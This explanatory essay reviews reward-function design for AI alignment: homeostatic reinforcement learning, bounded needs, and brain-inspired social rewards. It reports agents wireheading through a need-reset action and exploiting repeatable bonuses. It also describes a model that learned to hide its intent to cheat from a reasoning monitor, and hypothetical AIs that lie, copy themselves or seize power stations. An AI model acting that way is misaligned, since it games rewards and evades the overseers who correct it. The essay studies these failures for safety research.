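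In one of their experiments, a simulated animal lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every step on which it wasn't hungry, and nothing for drinking. But it couldn't eat while it was thirsty, and after a drink it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions and let the animal learn for 75,000 steps with each. This one led to the most fitness:

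| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The animal was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, being thirsty lowers the reward by a further 0.04, although thirst itself doesn't reduce fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone penalized thirst in this way. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some reward functions made the animal so keen to avoid thirst that it gained little fitness.

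A learner rewarded only for eating could eventually learn that water matters, as the value of food spread back to the steps before it. The thirst penalty spares it much of this learning. A learner that already knew how thirst affects eating might not need the penalty. The best reward function therefore depends on the learner's weaknesses as well as the goal, and one copied from people might work badly in a machine that learns differently. Somebody also has to define fitness for the search. Singh and colleagues could count the steps without hunger, but AI designers have no similar measure of how well a system serves people.

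### Reward as the relief of a need

The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in the 1940s that animals find it rewarding to reduce a bodily need. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a reward function that a reinforcement learner can use. Each need has a *set point*, such as a body temperature of 37°C. The *drive*, D, measures how far the body is from all its set points, and reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

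r = D(now) − D(next)

Suppose a cat's drive is the square of its distance from the ideal amount of food, and its reward is the drop in drive. If the cat is 3 units short, its drive is 9. A meal of 2 units leaves it 1 unit short, with a drive of 1, so the reward is 8. A second meal takes it 1 unit past the ideal amount, where the drive is still 1, so the reward is 0. A third leaves it 3 units past, with a drive of 9, so the reward is −8. The reward for the same meal depends on how full the cat is, even though the reward function stays the same.

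One need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. Suppose the drive is the straight-line distance from the set points for food and water. A cat that is 3 units short of food and has enough water gets a reward of 3 from a meal that ends its hunger. If it is also 4 units short of water, the same meal reduces its drive only from 5 to 4, for a reward of 1. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

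The theory can explain why animals sometimes act before they need anything. In one experiment, animals received a cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature faded over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up in advance, which causes a small deviation early and prevents a larger one later.

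In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck at a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not at one that sent the same amount straight to their stomachs. If reward were the actual relief of thirst, they should have learned to peck at both. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste to estimate how much relief is coming and rewards the animal at once. On this account, saccharin is rewarding despite having no calories because it tastes as if it contained energy.

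There is good evidence that bodily needs affect reward signals, including the experiment on hunger neurons in mice. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* extends the theory to dopamine and the appetite for salt. The exact formula is less certain, since Keramati and Gutkin mostly used it to reproduce results they already knew.

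Bodily needs can't account for the whole reward function. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues) lists behaviour that Hull's theory struggled to explain. Hungry rats sometimes explore a new place instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to do it. Monkeys press a bar to look out of a window. Children explore too soon after birth to have learned that exploring leads to food. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards that the body regulates, which leaves out novelty and company.

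### Why the learner has to discount

If future rewards count as much as present ones, the homeostatic reward doesn't give an animal any reason to hurry. Call the drive D₀ at the start, D₁ after one step, and so on. The total reward over three steps is:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − D₃

Everything in the middle cancels, so only the first and last drives matter. An animal that starved for a month and then ate would collect the same total as one that ate at once. With a discount factor γ below 1, the terms no longer cancel completely. If the drive ends at zero, the total is:

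D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping the later drives low, especially the earliest of them. This is Keramati and Gutkin's main result. Maximizing discounted reward is the same as minimizing discounted deviation from the set points. For example, with γ at 0.9:

| How the drive changes | Total without discounting | Total with discounting |
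|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, 4, 4, 0 | 4 | 3.24 |
| 4, 9, 9, 0 | 4 | 2.29 |

The best policy can let a drive rise for a while. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives the example of a fever, which raises body temperature above its set point but helps to end an infection.

They also mention a link to *reward shaping*, in which engineers add extra rewards to help a system learn faster. Extra rewards can easily change what the system ends up doing, but in 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form that leaves the best policy the same. The engineer gives every state a score, called its potential, and adds γ × potential(next) − potential(now) to the reward at each step. These additions cancel along any path, much as the drives do.

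If the potential is −D, the shaping reward is D(now) − γD(next). The homeostatic reward differs from it by one small term:

D(now) − D(next) = [D(now) − γD(next)] − (1 − γ)D(next)

The part in square brackets can speed up learning but can't change which policy is best. That depends only on the last term, a penalty on whatever drive remains. With γ at 0.99, this penalty is only 1% of the remaining drive at each step. So most of the reward a learner gets for relieving a need doesn't affect what it should do in the long run.

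### The safety argument for bounded needs

Many worries about AI are about a system that wants as much of something as possible, such as paperclips or money. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, argues that needs with set points are safer. An agent that has eaten enough gains nothing from more food, so it has no reason to hoard it. If it has several needs, it can't make up for a lack of water by eating more. The agent therefore gains less from extreme actions or from gaming any one measure.

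The formula for the homeostatic reward supports part of this argument. The reward an agent can still collect from its needs never exceeds its present drive. An agent whose needs are all met therefore can't gain anything from them by resisting shutdown, provided that no rewards or penalties follow the shutdown. If its needs tend to grow, shutdown would spare it some penalties. But it would also have no reason to protect itself from fatal damage.

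The limit applies only to the reward from needs. A useful machine also has to do a job, and its reward for the job may have no limit. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, describes a common way to combine the two:

reward = task reward − λ × deviation from the safe range

He suggests that this may keep task success from making up for severe internal instability. But a large enough task reward can still outweigh a fixed-weight penalty. Pihlakas recommends penalties that grow exponentially as a need gets further from its set point, which would make such trade-offs much harder to justify.

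The argument about extremes also has a gap. Suppose a robot needs its battery at 80%, and its power supply has a small chance of failing. Taking over the power station would reduce that chance. The gain is small, but nothing in the robot's needs counts against the takeover. A commenter on Pihlakas's post *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* raises a similar problem. An agent with modest needs could take a break while a program it had built pursued one of its goals without restraint. Pihlakas agrees that this is plausible, and replies that understanding homeostasis is necessary but not sufficient for a safe agent.

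Pihlakas built a set of small grid worlds to test whether agents can handle needs of this kind. Agents lose points for having too much food or water as well as too little. He expects this scoring to make reward hacking impossible. The table gives average scores when the layout changed between episodes. The third column has the best score from nine versions of three standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

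| World | Random actions | Best trained learner | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, the more the better | 0.9 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Food with a set point | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Food and water with set points | −181.8 | −182.1 | −185.5 | 16.1 |

The learners excelled at collecting food without limit but did no better than chance at eating the right amount. A few handwritten rules did well, so the task itself is not hard. GPT-4o-mini is a small language model from 2024, and Pihlakas tested it only once in each world, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. The trained learners had a million steps of practice and 100 trials each. Their failure suggests that rewarding moderation does not guarantee that a learner will discover how to be moderate.

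### An agent that can reset its own needs

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested directly whether a limit on reward protects it from tampering. The agents acted in a small grid world called DoorKey, where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The reward for reaching the goal was at most 1 and fell slightly the longer the agent took.

Each agent also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Every need started at 0.5 and grew slowly. Metoyer defined the drive as the sum of the squares of the needs, so it started at 0.75. The agents received the homeostatic reward whenever their drive fell, in addition to the reward for reaching the goal. They trained with PPO, an actor-critic method.

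Some agents could also take an easy action that reset all three needs to zero. This is a form of wireheading, because it changes the needs that determine the reward without advancing the task. Resetting at the very start gives a reward of 0.75, but resetting again soon afterwards gives almost none because the needs have hardly grown.

Metoyer proves that no policy can collect more than 0.75 from the needs in an episode, with or without the reset. An agent that fails the task therefore can't score more than 0.75 overall. The proof uses the formula for the discounted total, which subtracts every later drive from the first one.

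Only 2 of 80 training runs with the reset solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, in which agents had to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball, none of the 20 runs with the reset succeeded, while all 20 without it did. Metoyer had predicted that 6 would succeed.

The next table compares agents on DoorKey under one set of training conditions. The last column gives the typical share of steps that agents spent on the reset late in training.

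| What the agent had | Runs that solved the task | Steps spent on the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 | – |
| Task reward and needs, no reset | 20 of 20 | – |
| Free reset | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| Reset costing 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| Reset costing 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| Reset costing 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

Having bodily needs helped the agents a lot until they could reset those needs, and then they did worse than agents with no needs. A penalty of 0.1 for each press of the reset fixed the problem in all 20 runs, which surprised Metoyer, who had predicted only 3 successes. The agents still learned more slowly than they did without the reset.

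### A failure of the learner

Agents could earn more by using the reset and solving the task than by using the reset alone, so the results don't show that they preferred the reset to the task. Before discounting, an agent that presses the reset at the start and then reaches the goal in 17 steps, a typical shortest route, gets about 1.7. One that only presses the reset gets at most 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found a route on every one that solved the task and scored above 0.75. On DoorKey, the best routes he found with the reset scored at least 1.46 after discounting, while the trained agents scored about 0.7.

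The best policy tampers once or twice per episode and then does its task. The limit on reward therefore removed the incentive to abandon the task, as expected from the safety argument, but not the incentive to tamper. The problem was that PPO never found this policy.

The agents' behaviour fits this explanation. They didn't keep pressing the reset. In most settings their choices stayed close to random throughout training, and when needs grew slowly they pressed it less often than they would have by choosing at random. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about one episode in six. Most had reached the goal by chance early in training but hadn't learned how to get back to it.

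Metoyer suggests a cause but did not test it. There are seven actions, so an agent acting at random presses the reset about 91 times in 640 steps. This keeps its needs close to zero and earns it nearly all the reward they can provide. Picking up the key or opening the door then brings hardly any extra relief, so the needs no longer guide it towards the goal. The frequent small rewards from the reset might also outweigh the rare reward for reaching the goal.

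A rough calculation is consistent with the effect of the penalty for pressing the reset. With γ at 0.99, pressing it on one step in seven reduces the discounted return by about 0.14 if the penalty is 0.01 per press, and by about 1.4 if it is 0.1. The needs can provide 0.75, so an agent acting at random can still gain more than it loses under the smaller penalty, but not under the larger one.

The limit on reward did help prevent agents from repeating an action just to collect more reward. Metoyer also trained agents with a fixed bonus for every pick-up or door movement, which they could collect without limit. All 20 runs learned to exploit it by picking up and dropping the key, about 297 times per episode. With homeostatic needs and the same training settings, no run did this. Under other settings, fast-growing needs led many agents to pick up and drop the key repeatedly, but this was also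 a failure of learning, since it earned them less than solving the task.

Something like the fixed bonus may occur in animals. To explain why people overeat very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant, T, to the reward for every bite. If each bite provides one unit of food and T is 4, an animal whose drive is the square of its distance from the set point will behave as if the set point were 2 units higher. The bonuses also don't cancel out as changes in drive do, so the total reward no longer has a limit. A designer who adds a small fixed reward for "good behaviour" to a set of bounded needs would remove the limit in the same way.

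Metoyer's experiments used two simple worlds and one learning algorithm with nearly fixed settings. He did not vary the setting that encourages random choices, which might matter a lot here. The comparison with the best policy also came after the experiments. But the difference between 2 and 71 runs is too large to be chance, and it refutes the idea that a bounded reward is safe to leave within an agent's reach. It doesn't show that bounded needs lead to extreme behaviour, since these agents were mostly useless rather than dangerous. The engineering advice is to keep the reset out of the agent's reach or make the agent give up a lot to use it, and this holds however hunger works in the brain.

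### When one agent's needs affect another's

The agents described so far look after only their own needs. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) asked what would make such an agent feed another. Their simplest test has two agents and is based on experiments in which monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to the other, which can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low unless it is fed. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

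The researchers compared four versions of the agent with the food. The first responded only to its own energy. The second could also see its partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy. The third couldn't see it, but its partner's drive formed part of its own, which they call affective empathy:

D = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

The fourth had both coupled drives and the ability to see the partner's state. In all three test worlds, agents learned to help only when their drives were coupled. Seeing that the partner was starving made no difference by itself.

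In this test, low energy adds about 2.94 to an agent's drive. Suppose the agent with the food has high energy and its partner has low energy. If the agent passes the food, it goes without, which has a 10% chance of adding 2.94 to its drive, or about 0.29 on average. Without coupling, it gets no benefit in return, whether or not it can see its partner. With coupling, it gets a benefit of half of 2.94, or 1.47, which leaves a net benefit of about 1.18. If both agents have low energy, eating brings a benefit of 2.94 and passing brings 1.47, so the agent feeds itself first. A designer who wanted it to put its partner first would need a coupling weight above 1.

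The agent with coupling but no sight of its partner's state passed food often, including when its partner had plenty. The agent with both kinds of empathy was better at passing food when its partner needed it. Knowing the partner's state therefore improved the agent's help, although it couldn't motivate the agent to help. In a larger world where both agents could move, a coupled agent fetched food for a partner that was too weak to walk.

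Real agents can't read each other's energy directly, so Yoshida and Man also gave each agent an outward expression, five numbers that depended on its energy. The agent with the food learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same rule to its partner's expression. The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived in a world with five positions. Where the table has two numbers, they are for two ways of showing the agent its partner's state.

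| What the agent had | After learning to read expressions | Without learning to read them |
|---|---|---|
| Sight only | 356 or 342 | 368 or 295 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 or 2,812 | 1,125 or 1,182 |

Results varied a lot between runs, and the researchers can't explain why coupled agents did fairly well even when they couldn't read expressions properly. The method also assumes that both agents express the same need in the same way. That is reasonable for two monkeys, but a machine doesn't get hungry, so it can't learn from its own hunger what a hungry person looks like.

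The coupled agents' helping is unsurprising because the researchers included the partner's need in the reward. The more useful result is that information about the partner did not have the same effect without this coupling. Similarly, a language model that can describe a user's distress accurately may have no motive to relieve it.

Inferring needs from expressions also gives agents a new way to wirehead. If an agent could change its partner's expression without feeding it, the agent would estimate that its partner was less hungry and get the same reward as for a meal. Yoshida and Man's agents could not do this. Metoyer's results suggest that if they could do it easily, they might not learn to help at all.

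## Rewards modelled on human social drives

Yoshida and Man could make one agent's drive depend on another's energy because energy was a number in their program. No gene can store a number for how a particular friend feels, yet people often find a friend's pain painful. Steven Byrnes has spent years trying to work out how the brain produces this reaction. He thinks the choice of reward function is by far the most important way to influence what a brain-like AI will want.

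*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) argues that if people can act in ways that lead to a good future, a sufficiently human-like AI could too, and its designers could leave out drives such as bloodlust and status-seeking. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* calls for neuroscientists, AI engineers and alignment researchers to work together on reward functions. It adds that if no reward function can make a powerful AI care about people, that would also be useful to learn.

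### A part that learns and a part that steers

*Two subsystems*, a chapter of Byrnes's online series on the safety of brain-like AI, divides the brain into a *learning subsystem* and a *steering subsystem*. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Byrnes thinks it starts life producing useless output, like an untrained neural network, and learns what it knows from experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains innate rules, such as getting goosebumps when cold, and supplies the rewards that train the learning subsystem. On this view, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status largely because their steering subsystems reward different things.

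This division resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory in which evolution added a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one. Byrnes also rejects that theory. His division doesn't depend on its evolutionary story, because he thinks the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both parts.

He also argues that intelligence doesn't require social instincts. High-functioning sociopaths can understand the world and other people well but seem to lack some of the usual concern for others. If so, an AI that learned like a human brain wouldn't automatically become compassionate, and its designers would have to build in the right rewards.

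### How an innate circuit can refer to a friend

The steering subsystem somehow has to respond when a friend is suffering, but the cortex learns its concept of that friend, so genes can't specify which neurons will represent her. This is a version of the *symbol grounding problem*, the puzzle of how symbols in a thinking system become connected to the things they stand for.

Animals can sometimes avoid the problem with a separate, cruder sense. Mice run from a dark shape that expands overhead, because it is often a bird. This reaction relies on the brainstem's own visual system, which detects a few simple patterns from birth. Byrnes argues that evolution couldn't have wired the reaction to the visual cortex, because the cells there that will recognize birds differ from mouse to mouse. A detector like the brainstem's might respond to a human face or voice, but not to the news that a friend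 has lost her job.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (first published in 2024), Byrnes proposes that *short-term predictors* allow thoughts to trigger innate reactions. A predictor receives activity from the cortex and learns to forecast what an innate circuit is about to do. If a spider sets off an innate alarm, the predictor strengthens its connections from whatever the cortex was representing at the time, such as the spider's shape or its web. Later, those thoughts can set off the alarm even when no spider is present.

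Byrnes thinks that the brain reads other people's feelings with predictors that it trained on its own:

1. While you pay attention to your own body, a predictor learns which activity in the cortex goes with your own pleasure or distress.
2. When you notice another person, innate detectors switch on a signal that means "thinking of a conspecific", a member of the same species.
3. For a fraction of a second, this signal turns your attention away from your own body. Any activity in the cortex that represents feelings now reflects how the other person seems to feel.
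4. The predictor responds to this activity as usual. Because the signal is on, the steering subsystem treats the response as information about the other person.

The predictor must not learn during the last two steps. Somebody else's distress usually comes without any distress in your own body, so learning from those cases would gradually make the predictor stop responding.

Some researchers think empathy needs no such machinery. Beren Millidge argues that it arises naturally, because a brain that has learned to dislike its own pain will also dislike the sight of someone else's, which is similar. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn different feelings about similar things, such as tofu and feta. This is a good reason to doubt that the resemblance is enough to sustain empathy for a lifetime, but it doesn't show that the brain uses Byrnes's particular solution.

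### Generalizing before the reward

A learner can generalize either before or after the brain computes the reward, and Byrnes illustrates the difference with a spider. Suppose that seeing a big spider brings a reward of −8. If you close your eyes, the spider is still there, but the innate detector no longer responds, so the reward is 0. At first, "spider nearby, eyes closed" may have a learned value of −8 because it resembles seeing the spider. With a learning rate of 0.5, that value shrinks to −4 after one such experience, −2 after two and −1 after three, so you learn to treat closing your eyes as a solution to the problem.

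Now suppose a predictor contributes to the reward itself, and the thought of a nearby spider makes it produce a reward of −6. The learned value settles at −6 instead of shrinking to 0, so the learner still has a reason to get away. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls this generalization "upstream" of the reward.

A thought can be rewarding without any change in the outside world. If you realize that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment, you feel the pleasure now. You can also feel bad about a friend's illness while she is in another country. A reward that depended only on what you could see and hear at that moment would not explain either feeling.

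### Sympathy and approval

Two other quantities determine how another person's feelings affect you in Byrnes's model. One is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. The other is your bodily arousal, which tracks how important the encounter seems. In a simplified form:

social reward = friend or enemy × importance × how the other person seems to feel

Suppose a close friend has a friend value of 1 and an importance of 2, and seems to feel −3. Your reward is 1 × 2 × −3 = −6. If a distant acquaintance with the same friend value but an importance of 0.5 seemed to feel −3, your reward would be only −1.5. For an enemy with a friend value of −1 and an importance of 2, the same suffering would give you a reward of +6.

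Byrnes noticed that people often react most strongly to somebody's feelings when that person is thinking about them, for example when the two make eye contact. The same circuit would then teach people to care about what others think of them. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he gives its effects four names:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
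|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

Imagined approval can also trigger Approval Reward. Someone whose friends admire honesty can enjoy picturing their reaction to an honest act, even if the friends will never hear about it. Byrnes thinks people do this constantly, perhaps 10,000 times a day, and that it is the source of pride.

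He would give an AI the two rewards that apply to friends and leave out the two that apply to enemies. Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because an AI that wanted only to make people feel good might strap them to tables and drug them. Approval Reward can counteract this by making the AI proud of being honest and respecting people's wishes. But an AI without spite may fail to recognize it in people, if it has to recognize feelings by comparing them with its own.

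### Rewards for behaviour and rewards for thoughts

Most rewards in AI depend only on a system's visible actions and their results. Byrnes calls these "behaviorist" rewards. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that they will eventually produce AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to misbehave.

Suppose a system gains 5 points of reward by telling a lie and loses 10 if it is caught. If its overseers catch 60% of its lies, a lie yields 5 − 6 = −1 on average, so the system learns to be honest. If it becomes a better liar and they catch only 10%, a lie yields 5 − 1 = 4. Raising the penalty to 100 makes the average negative again, until the system lies so well that they catch only 1%. Byrnes expects the system to generalize the lesson that lying works to more serious acts, such as secretly copying itself onto the internet.

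A reward based on thoughts could avoid this. If the system loses 8 whenever it thinks of itself as deceiving somebody, a lie that gains 5 is worth 5 − 8 = −3, even when nobody could find out. Engineers already use curiosity rewards, which depend on a system's internal state because they encourage it to explore what it finds new or surprising.

When its instructions allowed cheating, MacDiarmid and colleagues' model learned to cheat without the wider misbehaviour, so the argument doesn't prove that the system will become a schemer.

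Thought-based rewards could also fail because a system learns to deceive people through thoughts that the detector misses. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a language model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough training, the model hid its intentions and kept cheating. A model's internal activity may be harder to disguise than its written reasoning, but the result suggests that penalizing bad thoughts may not remove the motive behind them. Byrnes accepts that his argument applies to at least some thought-based rewards.

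### Caring about the wrong things

An AI with human-like social rewards might not care about the right beings, which Byrnes calls the problem of the *moral circle*. He thinks people's innate detectors reliably respond to family members and ignore bacteria, but vary widely for cases in between, such as flies. An AI that failed to respond to people would be indifferent to them, while one that responded to teddy bears would waste resources on their welfare. Deciding which beings an AI should care about is a moral choice that can't be settled by neuroscience alone. Byrnes leans towards tuning an AI to care about people and relying on people's wishes to protect animals.

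Sympathy can also motivate an agent to shrink its own moral circle. Say a friend's suffering brings a reward of −6. Helping would end the suffering but carry a penalty of 3, while looking away would stop the bad feeling with no penalty. An agent with only Sympathy Reward should look away. It could also persuade itself that the friend is fine, or start to see the friend as an enemy. All three work like the reset in Metoyer's experiment. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is part of why people often help anyway. In this example, pride in being a compassionate person would have to bring a reward of more than 3.

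### Good conduct without a chance of getting caught

Human decency might depend on people having roughly equal power. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. A sufficiently capable AI might know that nobody could catch it. If it still wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it.

Byrnes works through the problem in a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist points out that Byrnes worries about getting caught in lies that would hardly bother anyone, and willingly annoys people by disagreeing with them in public. The optimist argues that pride in being honest explains this better than fear of disapproval does, and adds that people try to act in ways a fictional character would approve of, although the character can't reward or punish them. The pessimist answers that such pride may need occasional reinforcement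 from real people, and that people with unchecked power often behave badly.

Byrnes concludes that some good motives can survive a large difference in power, but only in the right kind of mind. His evidence is mostly introspection, along with the example of Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly humble. Even a very powerful politician depends on other people, so this example is weak evidence about an AI that doesn't depend on them.

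### When one motive crowds out the others

Byrnes also worries that the desire for a particular outcome could gradually override the desire to act well. For example, an AI might want both to maximize people's pleasure and to respect their norms. It could satisfy both desires by shifting the norms a little at a time until people accepted permanent drugged bliss.

The optimist replies that an AI that cared about norms would notice what it was doing and object. The optimist also argues that some strength of Sympathy Reward should affect the AI's choices without overwhelming everything else. Byrnes tentatively agrees that the problem isn't hopeless, but he doesn't know what the right strength is.

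The right strength might also change as the AI becomes more capable. Suppose that breaking a norm reduces its reward by 5 through lost pride. The AI will respect the norm while the most it could gain by breaking it is 3, but will break it if new technology makes a gain of 300 possible. Designers could therefore find a balance that works in every test but fails once the AI can achieve more.

If designers make an AI want the approval of an honest person, it may learn to seem honest, because that earns the approval. Byrnes prefers to start with an AI that dislikes being confused and enjoys understanding things. He thinks Approval Reward could turn this into pride in finding and sharing the truth, as he believes happened in his own case. The AI would then study the dangers of more advanced AI and explain people's options to them. He expects this plan to fail, but currently prefers it because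 he considers the alternatives worse.

### Looking for the brain's training signals

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argues in an essay for Asterisk that AI engineers have largely mastered two of the three ingredients of a learning system, its architecture and its learning rules, but have explored the third, its training signals, much less. Animals find things like play and exploration rewarding long before these help them survive, and Marblestone thinks engineers could learn from such signals.

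Several findings fit Byrnes's division of the brain. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if those regions contain many specific innate rules. But those regions also control breathing, hormones and body temperature, so the variety isn't direct evidence of complicated rewards. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. This makes it more plausible that a brain can train many separate predictors.

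Songbirds provide the best evidence that a reward can depend on something learned. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory, so the reward depends on a comparison inside the bird's brain. These dopamine error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. The songbird findings support the general idea of upstream generalization, but copying a song is very different from caring about a friend.

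There is also evidence that simple innate signals can teach complicated social concepts. In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman described a computer model that started with a detector for one object making another move. It used the detector to learn what hands look like. It then learned to tell where people were looking, based on the assumption that they tend to look at what their hands are doing. This shows that such a process can work, but not that babies use it.

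### Working backwards to the reward function

The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* is an essay by one of the researchers behind a roadmap for using neuroscience in AI safety. The roadmap examines several ways to infer the brain's goals. One is to train artificial networks on different goals and see which goal makes their internal activity best match the brain's.

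So far, this method doesn't distinguish well between goals. In one study, a network trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English predicted English speakers' brain activity equally well while they listened to podcasts. The listeners didn't speak German, so their brains can't have been learning to translate it. On nine vision datasets, the match between artificial networks and the brain has barely improved in six years.

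Another approach is to calculate rewards from dopamine. If dopamine signals the temporal-difference error, we can rearrange the equation:

r = δ + V(now) − γV(next)

Suppose the error δ is 0.3, the present state is worth 0.5, the next is worth 0.6, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The reward is then 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.54 = 0.26. If the present state is actually worth 0.7, the reward is 0.46, so a mistake about the present state's value causes an equally large mistake about the reward. The method also assumes that dopamine carries a single, well-understood error, which researchers dispute.

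Inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from behaviour instead, currently works best on small problems and relies on doubtful assumptions about how rationally people act. The roadmap suggests combining it with brain recordings, which few researchers have tried. It also notes that human rewards change with bodily needs, social situation and age, and that there is little data on rewards other than basic ones such as food. Social rewards, the most interesting ones for alignment, are therefore among the hardest to infer.

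Researchers could make more progress by mapping the circuits themselves in flies and mice. Marblestone thinks this would take very large brain-mapping projects and at least several years. He also warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not tell us how to steer a superintelligence.

### Reasons for doubt

Nobody has found the main parts of Byrnes's social circuit. In a discussion of *Social drives 2*, he says that, as far as he knows, scientists have not yet identified the neurons for "friend" and "enemy". He is confident about innate detectors and predictors, but calls his examples of specific social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". The 2026 preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still presents the theory as a sketch.

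The theory also has gaps in explaining behaviour. A reader of *Social drives 2* agreed that Approval Reward could explain why people follow norms, but asked why anyone would start punishing people who break them. Until punishment is common, it doesn't show others which norms you support. Byrnes suggested that punishment begins with ordinary conflicts. If Alice wants pizza and her sister argues for sushi, Alice may start to treat her as an enemy. Others learn to read such anger as a sign of what Alice values, and people can then show anger to win approval. This is plausible, but it relies on a change from friend to enemy that he hasn't worked out in detail.

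Many scientists also reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. Some psychologists think that people are born with specialized mechanisms for learning language and understanding other minds. Newly hatched chicks can behave as if hidden objects still exist, even without experience that could have taught them this. A learning rule that favours certain conclusions or an innate circuit outside the cortex could explain the chicks' behaviour, so the finding doesn't refute Byrnes. But if the cortex contains an innate concept of another person in pain, the brain may not need such an elaborate way to find that concept.

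Culture might matter more than reward. In *Cognitive Gadgets*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people inherit important ways of thinking through culture rather than genes. Children might absorb kindness in the same way. Byrnes replies that people imitate others because they want to, and that people in every culture have realized they could be unkind. This is a good argument that some motive is involved, but culture still strongly influences what earns approval. The same reward function could make one person proud of forgiving enemies and another proud of taking revenge. An AI's designers would therefore have to choose its companions and upbringing as well as its rewards.

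People are also an imperfect model of good conduct. The roadmap co-author writes in The Transmitter that we shouldn't assume everything about humans is safe, and that engineers needn't copy the whole brain. Byrnes agrees, but designers can choose the good parts only if they know which parts can work alone. If pride in honesty and the craving for status come from the same circuit, designers may not be able to include one without some of the other.

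The proposal may also be aimed at the wrong kind of AI. Language models learn a lot about kindness and norms from human text, without rewards like those in the brain. Byrnes doubts that language models will lead to general intelligence and expects developers to turn to systems that learn more like brains, but the strongest AI systems are still language models. Marblestone acknowledges that if language models are enough, Byrnes's theory is of little use for AI safety.

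Reward design still matters for language models. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* suggests text gives a model many possible ways to behave, and rewards select among them. Byrnes thinks his argument about getting caught will apply to language models if most of their ability comes from reinforcement learning. So the advice to look beyond visible behaviour could be useful even if his account of the hypothalamus is wrong.

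### How to test the proposal

Byrnes suggests finding the innate face detector in the brainstem and following its connections. If his theory is right, some of them should lead to neurons that signal "thinking of a conspecific". Experimenters could then silence those neurons with light. The animal should respond less to a companion's distress but normally to its own pain. If it responded less to both, the neurons would probably have a more general role.

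Experiments on rats could test the friend-or-enemy signal. In a 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues, rats freed only the trapped companions they felt friendly towards. Switching on the proposed "enemy" neurons should stop a rat from freeing a familiar companion, and might even make it work to prolong the companion's distress. Byrnes hasn't found evidence of such deliberate spite in rats, and acknowledges that they may have only the compassionate half of the circuit. Rats might also help because a happy squeak is rewarding in itself, so the experiment should include companions that the rat can't hear.

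Differences between people offer an easier way to test Byrnes's theory. It predicts that people with weak bodily arousal will tend to care more about status relative to compassion, because only intense encounters such as eye contact will affect them strongly. Byrnes hasn't checked this prediction, but he plans to compare the theory with existing personality research, which could also suggest how the strength of each drive affects the kind of adult a person becomes.

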